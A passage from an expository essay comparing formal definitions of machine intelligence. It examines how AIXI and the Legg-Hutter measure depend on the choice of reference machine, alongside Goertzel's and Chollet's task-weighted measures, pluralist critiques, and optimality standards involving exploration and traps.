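Their second construction does not require a finite lifetime. It starts with any policy π that a computer can carry out, such as "do nothing", and defines an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent deviates, it receives a reward of 0 from then on, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. The new prior gives this dogmatic environment a weight of 1/2 and multiplies all the old weights by ε/2, where ε is a small positive number.

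With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic environment has a weight of 0.5 and the ordinary mixture has 0.005, a ratio of 100 to 1. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are about 0.9901 and 0.0099. An AIXI with this prior updates its weights after each observation, but while it follows π, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the ratio doesn't change.

Now compare AIXI's options at any point, with all expected future rewards on a scale from 0 to 1:

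- If it keeps following π, it expects whatever the ordinary mixture predicts for π, because both hypotheses agree. Call this V.
- If it deviates, it expects at most 0.9901 × 0 + 0.0099 × 1 = 0.0099.

As long as V is greater than 0.01, following π is the only optimal action. Even if deviating had the maximum expected reward under the ordinary mixture, AIXI would stay with π for an expected reward of 0.02. It can deviate only when the expected reward from π is close to zero.

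AIXI may never notice that it is not in such a place. The thread *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an AIXI that keeps printing "I am stupid". The threat concerns only what would happen if it printed something else, and it never does, so no observation counts against it.

The original proof relies on the mixture ξ being one of the environments. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) removes this condition by giving every environment its own dogmatic twin. With weights of 0.99 for the twins and 0.01 for the originals, deviating yields a value of at most 0.01, and the conclusion is the same.

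### What happens to the scores

The dogmatic prior controls AIXI only while V, π's expected future reward, stays above the threshold. With discounting, this is enough to largely determine AIXI's score. If each reward counts for 0.95 times the one before, everything after the first 90 steps makes up less than 1% of the total. After each possible history of 90 steps, π has a positive expected reward, since some environment produces exactly that history and then gives full reward. There are only finitely many such histories, so the threshold can be set below all these expected rewards. AIXI then copies π for 90 steps whatever happens, and its value in any environment differs from π's by less than 0.01.

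Leike and Hutter use this to make an AIXI that is close to the worst possible agent. An agent that minimises its expected reward gets the lowest score. No computer can carry out that policy exactly, but a table of its moves for the first 90 steps comes within 0.01 of its score. With this table as the dogma, an AIXI built on the new machine comes within 0.02 of the lowest score on the old one, and longer tables bring it arbitrarily close. Both machines are universal, and the same AIXI has the highest possible score on the new one.

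Instead of changing the agent, one can keep it and rig the measure. Suppose a given AIXI's first action is "left". In a new environment, going left leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. Give this environment a weight of 0.99 and multiply all the old weights by 0.01:

- AIXI scores at most 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.
- Any agent that starts with another action scores at least 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99.

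The argument relies only on AIXI's first move, so it works equally well against any other agent that does not randomise. An agent that tosses a coin for its first move would score about 0.5.

Any computable policy, including "do nothing", can also come within ε of the highest score. An easy way is to put a weight of 0.99 on an environment that gives a reward of 1 for as long as the agent does nothing. "Do nothing" then scores at least 0.99, and no agent can score more than 1. The dogmatic prior has a similar effect, but it leaves the idle agent's rewards unchanged and makes every alternative worse.

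Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective. Their proofs show that it is subjective in the sense that it depends on the choice of machine, not that it is a matter of taste. Dropping the weights on environments doesn't solve the problem, because they also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

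### Why the invariance theorem does not help

All these constructions are consistent with the invariance theorem. No weight shrinks by more than a factor of 2^c, so an agent's new score is at least 2^(−c) times its old one.

This guarantee is very weak. With c = 7, an agent that scored 0.8 on the old machine is guaranteed only 0.8/128, or about 0.006, on the new one. A drop of about this size occurs in the game that punishes "left". The old weights there shrink by a factor of 100, a little less than 2^7, and AIXI keeps exactly one hundredth of its old score because it scores nothing in the added environment.

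The theorem guarantees that two agents keep their order only if their scores are extremely far apart. If changing the machine can shift complexities by up to c bits in either direction, A's score can fall by a factor of up to 2^c while B's rises by up to the same factor. A is therefore sure to stay ahead only if its original score was more than 4^c times B's. For c = 7, that factor is 16,384. For c = 100, at the low end of what Kolmogorov expected for reasonable machines, it is about 10^60.

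The same constant does little harm in prediction. Changing the machine raises the limit on a predictor's mistakes by at most about c. If the limit was 40 mistakes, c = 300 raises it to at most about 340, which is an error rate of 0.034% over a million predictions. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that theorists treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant, because the probabilities that two universal machines assign stay within constant factors of each other, and that they prove only theorems that hold for every machine.

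Prediction and action differ partly in how mistakes add up. A predictor loses one point out of a million for a wrong prediction, but an agent can lose every later reward through one wrong action. We therefore can't infer much about the reward an agent will collect from a bound on the number of its mistakes.

### The role of exploration

Predictors and agents also differ in the feedback they get. A predictor learns the right answer whether or not it guessed correctly, so hypotheses that mislead it lose weight, whereas an agent learns only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but generally not the rewards of actions it avoids. A dogmatic AIXI can therefore predict its own poor results perfectly without learning that better ones were available.

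A simple example is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. One machine pays 0.02 on average and the other pays 0.9. Playing the second machine once would show that the threat of hell is false, but an AIXI whose dogma is to play the first machine never tries the second as long as it expects more than 0.01 from staying with the first.

Even sequence prediction becomes hard when it is a task for an agent. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and the dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right. The dogmatic AIXI earns an average of 1/3, while a random guesser earns 1/2. AIXI receives the correct bits just as a predictor does, but its prior leaves open the possibility that its guesses affect later rewards. An agent that maximizes only the next reward succeeds at this task. Once it is nearly certain that the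 dogma's next guess is wrong, it expects almost no reward from following the dogma, so it has little to lose by trying the other bit.

AIXI can explore too little with any universal prior, whether it comes from a natural machine or a contrived one. Leike restates a result by Laurent Orseau, who calls it the "good enough effect". Exploring means giving up some reward, so after many fruitless attempts AIXI stops exploring and keeps its current strategy. If the environment later changes so that exploring would increase its reward, AIXI doesn't discover this. For every universal prior, there is an environment where AIXI eventually stays one half below the best achievable value. This doesn't imply a low score, because that environment may have a tiny weight.

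Agents that explore more can overcome a bad prior, but exploration is also dangerous. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) describes an agent that eventually acts optimally in every computable environment. It also shows that any agent with this guarantee will eventually be incapacitated, because it keeps trying things until it falls into a trap. The right amount of exploration depends on how likely traps are, and an agent that has not yet met any must rely on its prior to estimate that.

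### Are the bad machines just contrived?

The obvious defence is that nobody would use such machines. Leike and Hutter agree that both their machines are unnatural and offer them as a guide to what a natural machine should exclude. In the LessWrong thread, several contributors expected an ordinary language such as C++ to be safe, but admitted they were relying on instinct and had no proof.

Defenders of the measure can reasonably suspect that the bad machines are contrived. No one has shown that an ordinary language gives a hundred times more weight to a threat of hell than to everything else. The theorems prove that bad universal machines exist, but not how common they are or whether anyone would pick one by accident. Defenders still need a definition of "contrived" that does not simply mean "gives the wrong ranking". Requiring a short interpreter between the machines is not enough, since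 an ordinary machine and a rigged one can differ by only seven bits.

Even two machines that compute the same outputs can affect an agent differently. Leike's example uses AIXItl, a version of AIXI that Hutter designed to run on a real computer. AIXItl searches for programs that choose actions and estimate the reward they will earn, and it runs a program only if it can prove that the estimates are never too high. Leike builds a machine that spends a little time at each step searching for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic. If it found one, it would output an impossibly high estimate. Assuming that arithmetic is consistent, this never happens, and the machine behaves exactly like an ordinary one. But by Gödel's theorem arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl can never prove that any program's estimates are sound. It therefore approves no program and is paralysed, even though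 this machine gives every environment the same weight as the ordinary one does.

The defence is also more convincing for large differences than for small ones. Even if "do nothing" never scored higher than a capable learner under any ordinary language, two ordinary languages could still produce different rankings of capable agents with nearly equal scores, such as C and D in the earlier example.

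### Would training first solve the problem?

Shane Legg and Joel Veness have claimed that AIXI does well on any machine if it can first train on samples. This is somewhat plausible, because AIXI can learn whatever rule the tester uses to produce the samples. If the tester uses the rigged measure, AIXI soon learns that "left" almost always leads to zero, and it can start the real test with another action.

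A dogmatic AIXI left to itself would follow π throughout its training, so the training has to include actions that it would not choose. One contributor to the *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* thread proposed that an operator override the agent's controls and force it to try many different actions, arguing that all universal priors should lead to the same result given enough time. Another asked how the operator could know when the agent had explored enough. The prior might favour a world like ours except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun, and no sensible training would test that.

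A small change to the dogmatic prior supports the second contributor by showing that no fixed amount of training works for every machine. Suppose the training lasts a million steps, and the dogmatic environment punishes deviations from π only after that. During training it makes the same predictions as the ordinary mixture, whatever the operator forces the agent to do. The ratio is therefore still 100 to 1 when training ends, and the inequality applies from the next step on.

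If the machine is fixed, however, enough training can overcome a bad prior. According to Leike, an agent that acts to gain information eventually learns to predict the value of every policy, including those it has not followed, and it could then switch to collecting rewards. But it would have to know the true environment to tell when it was safe to switch, so nobody can say in advance how much training is enough.

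Even successful training would protect only AIXI's score from the choice of machine. On the measure that rewards inaction, an agent that does nothing still scores at least 0.99 after any amount of training, but on another machine it scores far less. The ranking of the agents below AIXI therefore depends on the machine as much as before. A tester who draws the training samples according to one set of weights must also choose those weights first.

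### Answers since 2015

Hutter and his collaborators have kept the theory and mostly accepted the criticism. Catt, whose thesis Hutter supervised, proved that another free choice, the set of possible rewards, does not affect how well a Bayesian agent performs in the long run. Leike and Hutter's results rule out such a theorem for the choice of machine. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, present AIXI as the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behaviour. Leike and Hutter had said that it might keep this role, but as a relative theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states that a badly chosen universal prior, such as the dogmatic prior, can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally.

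Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give the most direct answer in *From AGI to ASI*, a report whose authors include both Legg and Hutter. They discuss the objection that averaging over all computable worlds is the wrong way to measure systems that have to be useful in ours. Excluding some worlds would require strong assumptions, they write, and choosing a different universal machine is a softer way to achieve the same end. They note that researchers often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit because of the invariance theorem, but add that it may matter in practice.

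As a practical remedy, Genewein and colleagues suggest collecting as much data as possible "from interesting sources" and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. Patterns that are common in the data would then have short descriptions, so the data would serve the purpose of the reference machine.

This is probably the best available protection against absurd priors, since a system trained on records of the real world has little reason to expect hell for every unusual action. It is weaker where the records lack relevant information. Genewein and colleagues themselves observe that watching others act may not be enough to learn how to make decisions, and a bad prior does harm through actions whose results the agent has never seen. Someone must also decide which sources are interesting, and that decision affects which environments count as simple.

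## The case for stating whose tasks count

If someone has to decide which environments matter, the tester can state that decision in the measure, where everyone can inspect it. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposed such a measure, "pragmatic general intelligence", which scores an agent using stated weights on environments and goals. He wanted it to fit people and practical AI systems, which are fairly general but specialised for the worlds they work in. Goertzel and Monroe, in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, expect any intelligence with limited resources to combine generality and specialisation in this way. Humans, for instance, are smarter in three dimensions than in seventeen.

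### Goertzel's weights

Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, restates the measure as

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × V(π, μ, g, T)

The sum runs over environments μ, goals g and time intervals T. The weight ν(μ) is how much an environment counts, and γ(g, μ) is how much a goal counts within it. The factor τ is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over an interval of that length, and 0 otherwise. V is the agent's expected total reward during the interval. A goal is a function that turns the history so far into a reward. The agent receives the goal as an input alongside its observations, so a low score is less likely to mean that the agent never found out what the task was.

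If ν(μ) is 2^(−K(μ)) and each environment comes with a single goal and time span, Π ranks agents exactly as Υ does. Goertzel's measure thus generalizes Legg and Hutter's and leaves the weights open.

Suppose a delivery firm makes 80% of its trips in the city and 20% in the country. In the city, speed counts for three quarters and careful handling for one quarter, and in the country they count equally. Multiplying ν by γ gives the weights in this table:

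| | City, speed | City, care | Country, speed | Country, care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fast robot | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Careful robot | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The fast robot scores 0.75 and the careful robot 0.68. For a rural firm with the same goals but 80% of its trips in the countryside, the fast robot scores 0.675 and the careful one 0.695, so the order reverses.

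Neither firm has made a mistake, because each score predicts how well a robot will do on that firm's own deliveries. A firm can also discover that its weights are wrong. If a manager counts the trips and finds that only half are in the city, the manager has to change ν. Nobody can check the weight 2^(−K(μ)) this way, because no observation shows how much an environment ought to count. Goertzel also describes a method for estimating his quantities from observations of a real system in a real environment.

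The user still has to supply the environments, goals, time spans and reward sizes, and Goertzel's sum may not be finite for every choice of these. More seriously, a count of past trips gives no weight to situations that have never occurred, such as a flood that closes every bridge. Dealing with such situations is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence. To give them some weight, the firm has to judge what might happen beyond its records, and a universal prior is one way to do so. Stated tasks therefore work best when the future resembles the records.

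### Dividing by resources

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that Υ gives two agents that act identically the same score even if one needs infinitely more computation. Goertzel's "efficient" version divides the reward for each task by Q, the resources used on it. Q combines memory, time and energy in one number, and if it varies by chance, the formula averages over its possible values. If the fast robot uses 5 units on every delivery and the careful robot uses 2, their scores for the city firm become 0.15 and 0.34, and the careful robot moves ahead.

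Legg and Hutter argue that the definition does not need to mention limited resources, because if these limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent already operates under them. This is convincing where an environment gives slow agents less reward, but less convincing for costs outside the task, such as the electricity bill.

Division also gives too high a score to agents that use very few resources. A device that earns only 0.05 but uses 0.01 units scores 5, about fifteen times as much as the careful robot. Someone also has to decide how much memory is worth a second of computing in order to combine memory, time and energy into Q, which adds another weight. Goertzel suggests instead treating resources as separate objectives and calling one system better only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. This avoids the need for an exchange rate but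 leaves the two robots unranked, since one delivers better results and the other uses fewer resources.

Goertzel also measures breadth, separately from skill. He calculates the share of an agent's weighted success that comes from each context (a combination of environment, goal and time span), then takes the entropy of those shares, which measures how evenly the success is spread. With four equally weighted contexts, an agent that succeeds only at chess has a breadth of 0 bits. An agent that performs equally in all four has 2 bits, whether it performs well or badly. This usefully distinguishes a narrow expert from a mediocre generalist, but the result depends on how the tester divides the contexts. If the tester lists playing chess as white and playing chess as black separately, the chess agent's breadth rises from 0 to 1 bit.

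### Chollet's scope of tasks

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, rejects the idea of an absolute scale of intelligence. He argues that a system is only ever general over some range of tasks. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can do many different sports, but all of them suit a human body on the surface of the Earth.

He finds the same kind of limit in human thinking. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. The two problems look much alike to a computer scientist, but only finding the short route resembles anything our ancestors had to do. People can likewise solve packing puzzles in two dimensions, but they struggle in three and are practically helpless in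 four.

These examples show that human abilities are uneven, but not that an absolute scale is impossible. Legg and Hutter could give humans a lower score for being bad at long routes. Chollet's argument also depends on the fact that any such score requires weights on short and long routes, and the no-free-lunch theorems rule out equal weights as a neutral choice.

Chollet does not equate intelligence with skill, even within a given scope of tasks. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs tests following his definition, explains that developers can give a system skill through unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a scope of tasks, given its priors (what it knows before training), its experience (the relevant information it receives during training) and the difficulty of generalising.

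For one task and one course of training, his formula has the form

value × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full version averages over the tasks in the scope and the possible courses of training. Value is how much the tester cares about the task, which Chollet calls subjective. The other three terms are fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task to the required standard. Suppose that program is 1,000 bits long, and a system starts with 200 of those bits built in and gets 300 from training. The remaining 500 bits, which the training does not reveal, are the generalisation difficulty. If the task has a value of 1, the system's score is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. If the developers had built in 400 bits, so that only 300 remained after the same training, the score would be 0.3 / (0.4 + 0.3), or about 0.43, even though the final skill would be the same.

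A fair comparison between people and machines has to account for what each starts with. Nobody can remove a person's innate knowledge, so Chollet proposes tests that require only that knowledge, and wants machines to start with no more. His list of innate knowledge, taken from developmental psychology, includes the ideas that objects persist and move as wholes and that some things act on purpose. It also includes small numbers, simple counting, and basic geometry, such as symmetry and whether one thing is inside another.

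These priors make the comparison fair to humans. But a machine designed around sound, or around networks with no spatial layout, may do poorly on the same tests for reasons that have little to do with how efficiently it learns. Chollet accepts this because he aims to measure human-like intelligence.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, praises the definition but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" is only efficiency in acquiring skill. One of its speakers prefers to call such efficiency a manifestation of intelligence. That seems fair, because a doctor who took twenty years to become an excellent diagnostician may strike most people as very intelligent even if they don't know how many cases she needed.

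### Does the formula escape the reference machine?

Chollet measures information by program length, so he also needs a reference machine. He fixes a universal Turing machine and notes that choosing a different one would change the lengths by at most a constant, which is the invariance theorem again.

His formula is less sensitive to that constant than Υ is because it does not put program lengths in an exponent, so a small change in the length of a long program has little effect on the score. In the example with the 1,000-bit program, ten extra bits of generalisation difficulty raise the score from 1 to 1.02, whereas in Υ, ten extra bits reduce an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

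A larger change can still reverse a ranking. Suppose the solution to a task consists of some geometry, which takes 300 bits on an ordinary machine, and a rule that takes 200. Training reveals the geometry and half of the rule, so 100 bits remain to be generalised. Two learners start with no relevant knowledge. Learner X has to see the geometry twice but picks up its half of the rule immediately. Learner Y picks up the geometry immediately but has to see the rule three times. Chollet's formula counts information again whenever a system receives it without having absorbed it before, so X needs 600 + 100 bits of experience and Y needs 300 + 300. The length of the whole solution cancels out of the formula, which leaves:

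- X scores 100/700, or about 0.14
- Y scores 100/600, or about 0.17

On a machine that has geometrical operations built in, the same geometry might take only 10 bits. X then needs 20 + 100 bits of experience and Y needs 10 + 300, so X scores about 0.83 and Y about 0.32. The learners behave as before, but slowness at geometry now lowers a score very little.

Chollet's formula therefore depends on the machine too. He has a better answer to this than Legg and Hutter do, because he has already said whose intelligence he is measuring. He can justify choosing a machine on which basic geometry and counting have short programs, because it suits a test based on human priors. That justification does not work for a test that claims to be universal. Scoring the puzzles he published with his definition avoids the problem, since it involves counting correct solutions and not computing program lengths.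 The score then depends on which puzzles people select, much as the formula's result depends on which machine they choose.

### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

Chollet's claim that humans are specialists became the subject of a public argument in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and until then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that every finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain is extremely general, since in principle it can learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that they disagreed mostly about vocabulary. He granted that a trained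 person with unlimited pens and paper could compute anything a computer can, but said this person would be hopelessly inefficient at the great majority of problems.

Both claims can be true. Hassabis is talking about what a brain could eventually learn, and by that standard an old laptop with enough extra memory is as general as any computer. LeCun is talking about efficiency under limited resources, which is closer to what Goertzel and Chollet measure. But his argument also needs a way of counting problems, and the dispute is more about which problems to count than about brains. If "the great majority" means a majority of all possible problems, weighted equally, then every efficient system is a specialist, including any that humans could build, and the word "general" has no use. If it means a majority of the problems people meet, humans do rather well.

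### Is there one scale at all?

Goertzel and Chollet let the tester choose the weights but still produce one number. Pluralists doubt that this number means anything. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe a spectrum of opinion among AI researchers. Realists hold that intelligence is one process common to all systems, that science can discover it and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists hold that there are many such processes, each of which makes sense only in its own context, and that there is no common standard for comparing them.

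Oldenburg and colleagues place Υ on the realist side because weighting environments and summing the results assumes that the environments are commensurable, meaning that success in one can compensate for failure in another. This objection would remain even if someone found a perfectly natural reference machine. With equal weights, agents A and B from the earlier example tie at 1.5 each. If the tester rescaled the rewards in environment 3 so that B got 0.4 instead of 0.8, and A still got 0.1, B's total would fall to 1.1 and A would win. Legg and Hutter would correctly reply that this is a different environment and that Υ already includes both versions, but the relative weight of the two versions still depends on the reference machine.

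The charge describes Υ correctly, but it doesn't show that environments can never be measured on a common scale. The delivery firm can compare speed with care because late parcels and broken ones both cost it money. Oldenburg and colleagues also say that Hutter's AIXI presupposes one policy that maximises value in every context, but AIXI requires only a policy that maximises a weighted average of value across contexts.

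Someone who refuses to trade off performance on one task against another can still rank agent A above agent B if A does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. This may happen often on a short list of tasks, but Leike and Hutter's result on Pareto optimality rules it out across all computable environments.

Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate pluralism with the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking the directions and distances it has walked. The same method would fail badly in a forest, where obstacles force detours and landmarks are plentiful. A realist can say that ants and forest animals have different solutions to one abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty. A pluralist replies that this problem exists only in the mind of the person analysing the animals. The realist can defend a limited ranking without winning this argument.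 If a tester wants a robot that returns to base across a desert, the ant's method is better for that purpose, whatever problem the ant is solving.

Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of pluralism. If every strategy that works in its own niche counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that other properties, such as how dangerous a system is, might then be more useful to study.

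### Replacing intelligence with generality

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose such a replacement in another paper, *On the Measure of a Model*. They want evaluators to drop "intelligence" and measure generality, which they define as a model's expected performance on tasks drawn from a distribution Q. They compare three engineers who build robots for sport. One assumes that the important tasks are known in advance, trains her robot for handball and badminton, and finds that it fails at polo. Another assumes that an "athletic intelligence" lies behind all three games, but no single quantity captures their conflicting demands. The third aims for good average performance over all three games and succeeds without either assumption.

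This removes the doubtful assumption that a hidden trait called intelligence explains the results, but the weights must still be chosen. Like Υ and Π, the definition averages performance over weighted tasks, and Q is the weighting. Polo counts in the example only because Q includes it. The paper also gives a theorem that evaluating on n tasks tightens the error bound by a factor of about the square root of n, but this applies to future tasks drawn from the same Q.

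Dhar and colleagues see that two models may have the same average even though one fails at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. They therefore also look at how a model's success changes with task difficulty. They compute how widely its success is spread around the average difficulty of the tasks it solves, and call the inverse of that spread its generality.

As written, this formula can give a lower generality score to a model that can do more. A model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond has a generality of about 3.5, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 4 has only about 0.43. The second model's spread is wider only because it is more able. The tester must also choose a scale for difficulty.

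### Ranking agents unlike humans

Universalists can object that a score based on human tasks is useless for agents unlike humans. Legg and Hutter write that a definition should not be limited to particular senses, environments or goals. A test built on human priors can measure how well a dolphin solves human puzzles, but we could infer little about its intelligence from a low score. A machine far better than people at tasks outside the human range would get no credit for them.

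The stated tasks need not be human ones. A tester could use tasks that matter to dolphins, or a list that includes both kinds. But if a human scores 0.8 on human tasks and a dolphin scores 0.8 on dolphin tasks, the tester cannot conclude that they are equally intelligent, because that comparison requires a common list of tasks and common weights.

Υ provides both, so it gives an answer where separate lists give none. But when two agents are good at entirely different things, the answer depends most on the weights, which depend on the reference machine. A machine with short programs for tracking echoes in water will favour the dolphin, and one with short programs for grammar will favour the human. The universalist has a stronger case when the agents face the same unfamiliar tasks. People who write lists tend to include tasks they already know, while a broad sample of computable environments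 can contain tasks none of them would have thought of. Testers could use such a sample to find gaps in their lists without accepting its weights as the true ones.

### Judging definitions by their usefulness

Perhaps none of these definitions has to be the correct one. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) adopts a method the philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed for the concept of probability. The method, which he called explication, replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for scientific use. Carnap thought the everyday concept was too vague for its replacement to be right or wrong, so one could ask only whether the replacement was satisfactory, and more satisfactory than its rivals.

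Carnap held that a new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. The similarity criterion rules out defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, however precisely we can measure it. But the similarity need not be perfect. Zoologists stopped counting whales as fish because a narrower concept of fish let them state more general laws. A concept is fruitful if it helps scientists formulate such laws, and Chen admits that only the future can show whether a given concept does.

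Chen also warns that words like "broad" and "complex" make a definition inexact. Legg and Hutter's "wide range of environments" has this fault, and their formula corrects it only once someone names the reference machine. Goertzel's formula becomes exact when the user states the weights, and Chollet's needs a stated scope, task values and machine. Exactness is therefore a reason to state these choices openly, whichever definition one prefers. Υ is similar to what people mean by "intelligence" in its breadth, and Chollet's definition is similar in its treatment of learning, but neither covers everything people mean by the word.

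Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions, which he considers the most satisfactory definition for comparing humans with AI. A tester who adopts this definition still has to choose tasks, because someone must decide which predictions and which benefits count.

He also wants "intelligent" to mean the same thing whether we are comparing two machines or two people, since using one word for two concepts causes misunderstandings. Carnap's work on probability suggests another way to avoid them. He found that people who argued about probability meant two different things by it: how strongly evidence supports a claim, and how often something happens in the long run. No broader concept covered both, so he kept both and gave them separate names. Intelligence may need the same treatment. Someone buying a translation system wants to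 know how well it will translate the documents she has, and Goertzel's measure with her own weights can express that. A linguist who wants to know how quickly the system could learn a newly discovered language from a few recordings is asking about something closer to Chollet's efficiency, and a different system may be best for her.

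## The case for a measure that needs no reference machine

The reference machine affects Legg and Hutter's measure only through the weights it gives to environments. Someone who wants to avoid both a reference machine and a list of tasks could therefore compare agents without weighting environments. They could also set a standard that an agent can meet whichever universal machine its designers used.

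### When no rival is better everywhere

In 2002 Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal whichever universal prior it uses, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in this sense.

No policy π is dominated by a rival. A rival that dominated π would have to act differently from it after some history that both can produce, because otherwise the two would earn the same rewards everywhere. For example, both might start with "up" and see a green light, after which π goes left and the rival goes right. Some environment shows a green light and gives no reward after "up", then gives a reward of 1 at every step if the next action is "left" and 0 forever if it is anything else. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a maximum value of 1, π has a value of 0.95 in this environment and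 the rival has 0, so the rival does not dominate π.

This environment is computable even if π is not, because its program stores only a short history and one action. It also needs only finitely many internal states, so leaving out more complicated worlds would not help.

The proof also works if π does nothing or tries to lose, so Pareto optimality requires no choice of machine but does not distinguish good agents from bad ones. Ranking agents requires letting gains in some environments make up for losses in others. Hutter's "balanced" version of Pareto optimality does this by weighting the differences between two agents with a prior. Leike shows that an agent is optimal in this sense exactly when it has the highest Υ, so the result again depends on the choice of reference machine, which determines the weights.

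### Doing well eventually

A more demanding standard is asymptotic optimality. An agent meets it if, in every environment, its value approaches the best value still available from its current position. The difference between the two values is the agent's shortfall. The strong form requires the shortfall itself to go to zero with probability 1, while the weak form requires this only of its average over time.

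Suppose an agent rests in a room that pays 0.5 per step. It can also spend five unpaid steps walking down a corridor to try a door. In one world the door never opens. In each of the others it unlocks at some particular step, and from then on it leads to a reward of 1 per step for ever. With a discount factor of 0.95, the agent's options have these values:

- Resting is worth 0.5.
- Walking to an unlocked door is worth about 0.77.
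- Walking to a locked door and then returning to rest is worth about 0.39.

If the agent ever stops checking the door, then in a world where the door unlocks later, it stays 0.27 below the best available value forever. If it never stops, then in the world where the door stays locked, it falls at least 0.11 short of the best value each time it sets out to check. A deterministic agent must do one or the other, so it cannot be strongly optimal in all these worlds. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no such agent is strongly optimal across all computable environments. Leike stresses that their theorem does not cover agents that randomise.

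The weak form is easier because the agent can check less and less often. If it sets out for the door at steps 1,000, 4,000, 9,000, 16,000 and so on, it makes 31 trips in the first million steps and spends 155 steps walking, about 0.016% of its time. This share keeps shrinking, so the average shortfall goes to zero if the door stays locked. If the door unlocks, the agent eventually finds out.

AIXI fails even the weak form because of the "good enough effect". Lattimore designed BayesExp, which adds extra exploration to AIXI, and proved that it is weakly optimal if its horizon, which is how far ahead it looks, grows more slowly than its age. If the horizon grew in proportion to the agent's age, each round of exploration would take up a fixed share of the agent's life, and no agent could be weakly optimal without randomising.

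BayesExp meets the standard whichever universal machine is used. Even if it starts with a dogmatic prior, it must eventually act despite the threat of hell wherever something better is available. But this guarantee holds only in the limit. A bad prior can delay good behaviour for any length of time, and an agent that wastes its first billion steps can still pass if it acts like BayesExp afterwards, so no finite test could show whether an agent meets the standard.

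### What exploration costs

Leike and Hutter doubt that weak optimality is a good standard, partly because BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

An example from Leike shows that exploration can lose a lot of reward even where nothing is dangerous. The agent uses Thompson sampling, which means it draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. Leike proved that the expected shortfall of such an agent goes to zero in every environment. Now suppose that one slot machine pays 0.99 per play. Among 100 others, one pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, and the agent does not know which one pays. Over 100 plays, an agent that stays with the first machine earns 99, only 1 less than it could have earned with perfect knowledge.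 An agent using Thompson sampling tries about 50 of the others before it finds the best one, and loses about 50. It does better in the long run, but few people would call it the more intelligent agent over those 100 plays.

An agent can also pass by ruining its own prospects, because its shortfall is measured against the best it can still do from its current position. Suppose one of two doors leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. If it picks the wrong door, it will never receive any reward, but its shortfall is zero because it can no longer do better. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can therefore become weakly optimal by heading for traps.

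The natural correction is to count regret, the total reward an agent has lost compared with following the best policy from the start. An agent that has spent m steps behind the wrong door has a regret of m. But if the doors are swapped in a second world, then whichever door an agent picks, its regret grows by 1 per step in one of the two worlds. So no agent can keep its regret low in every computable environment.

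Leike shows that if agents can recover from their mistakes and the discount function is suitable, the average regret of Thompson sampling per step goes to zero. Hutter has a similar result for Bayesian agents that consider only finite worlds in which every situation recurs whatever the agent does. These agents are strongly optimal in such worlds with any prior, provided their horizon keeps growing. If the horizon stays fixed, as it does with a discount factor of 0.95, a dogmatic prior can trap them even in these worlds.

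These results don't depend on the reference machine, and they show that the trouble with bad priors comes largely from mistakes that cannot be undone. But someone has to decide to leave out worlds with traps, which is hard to justify for agents in a world where people can die. The standard also gives only a pass or a fail, so it cannot rank a strong chess program above a copy that loses on purpose, because both fail.

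### Environments as voters

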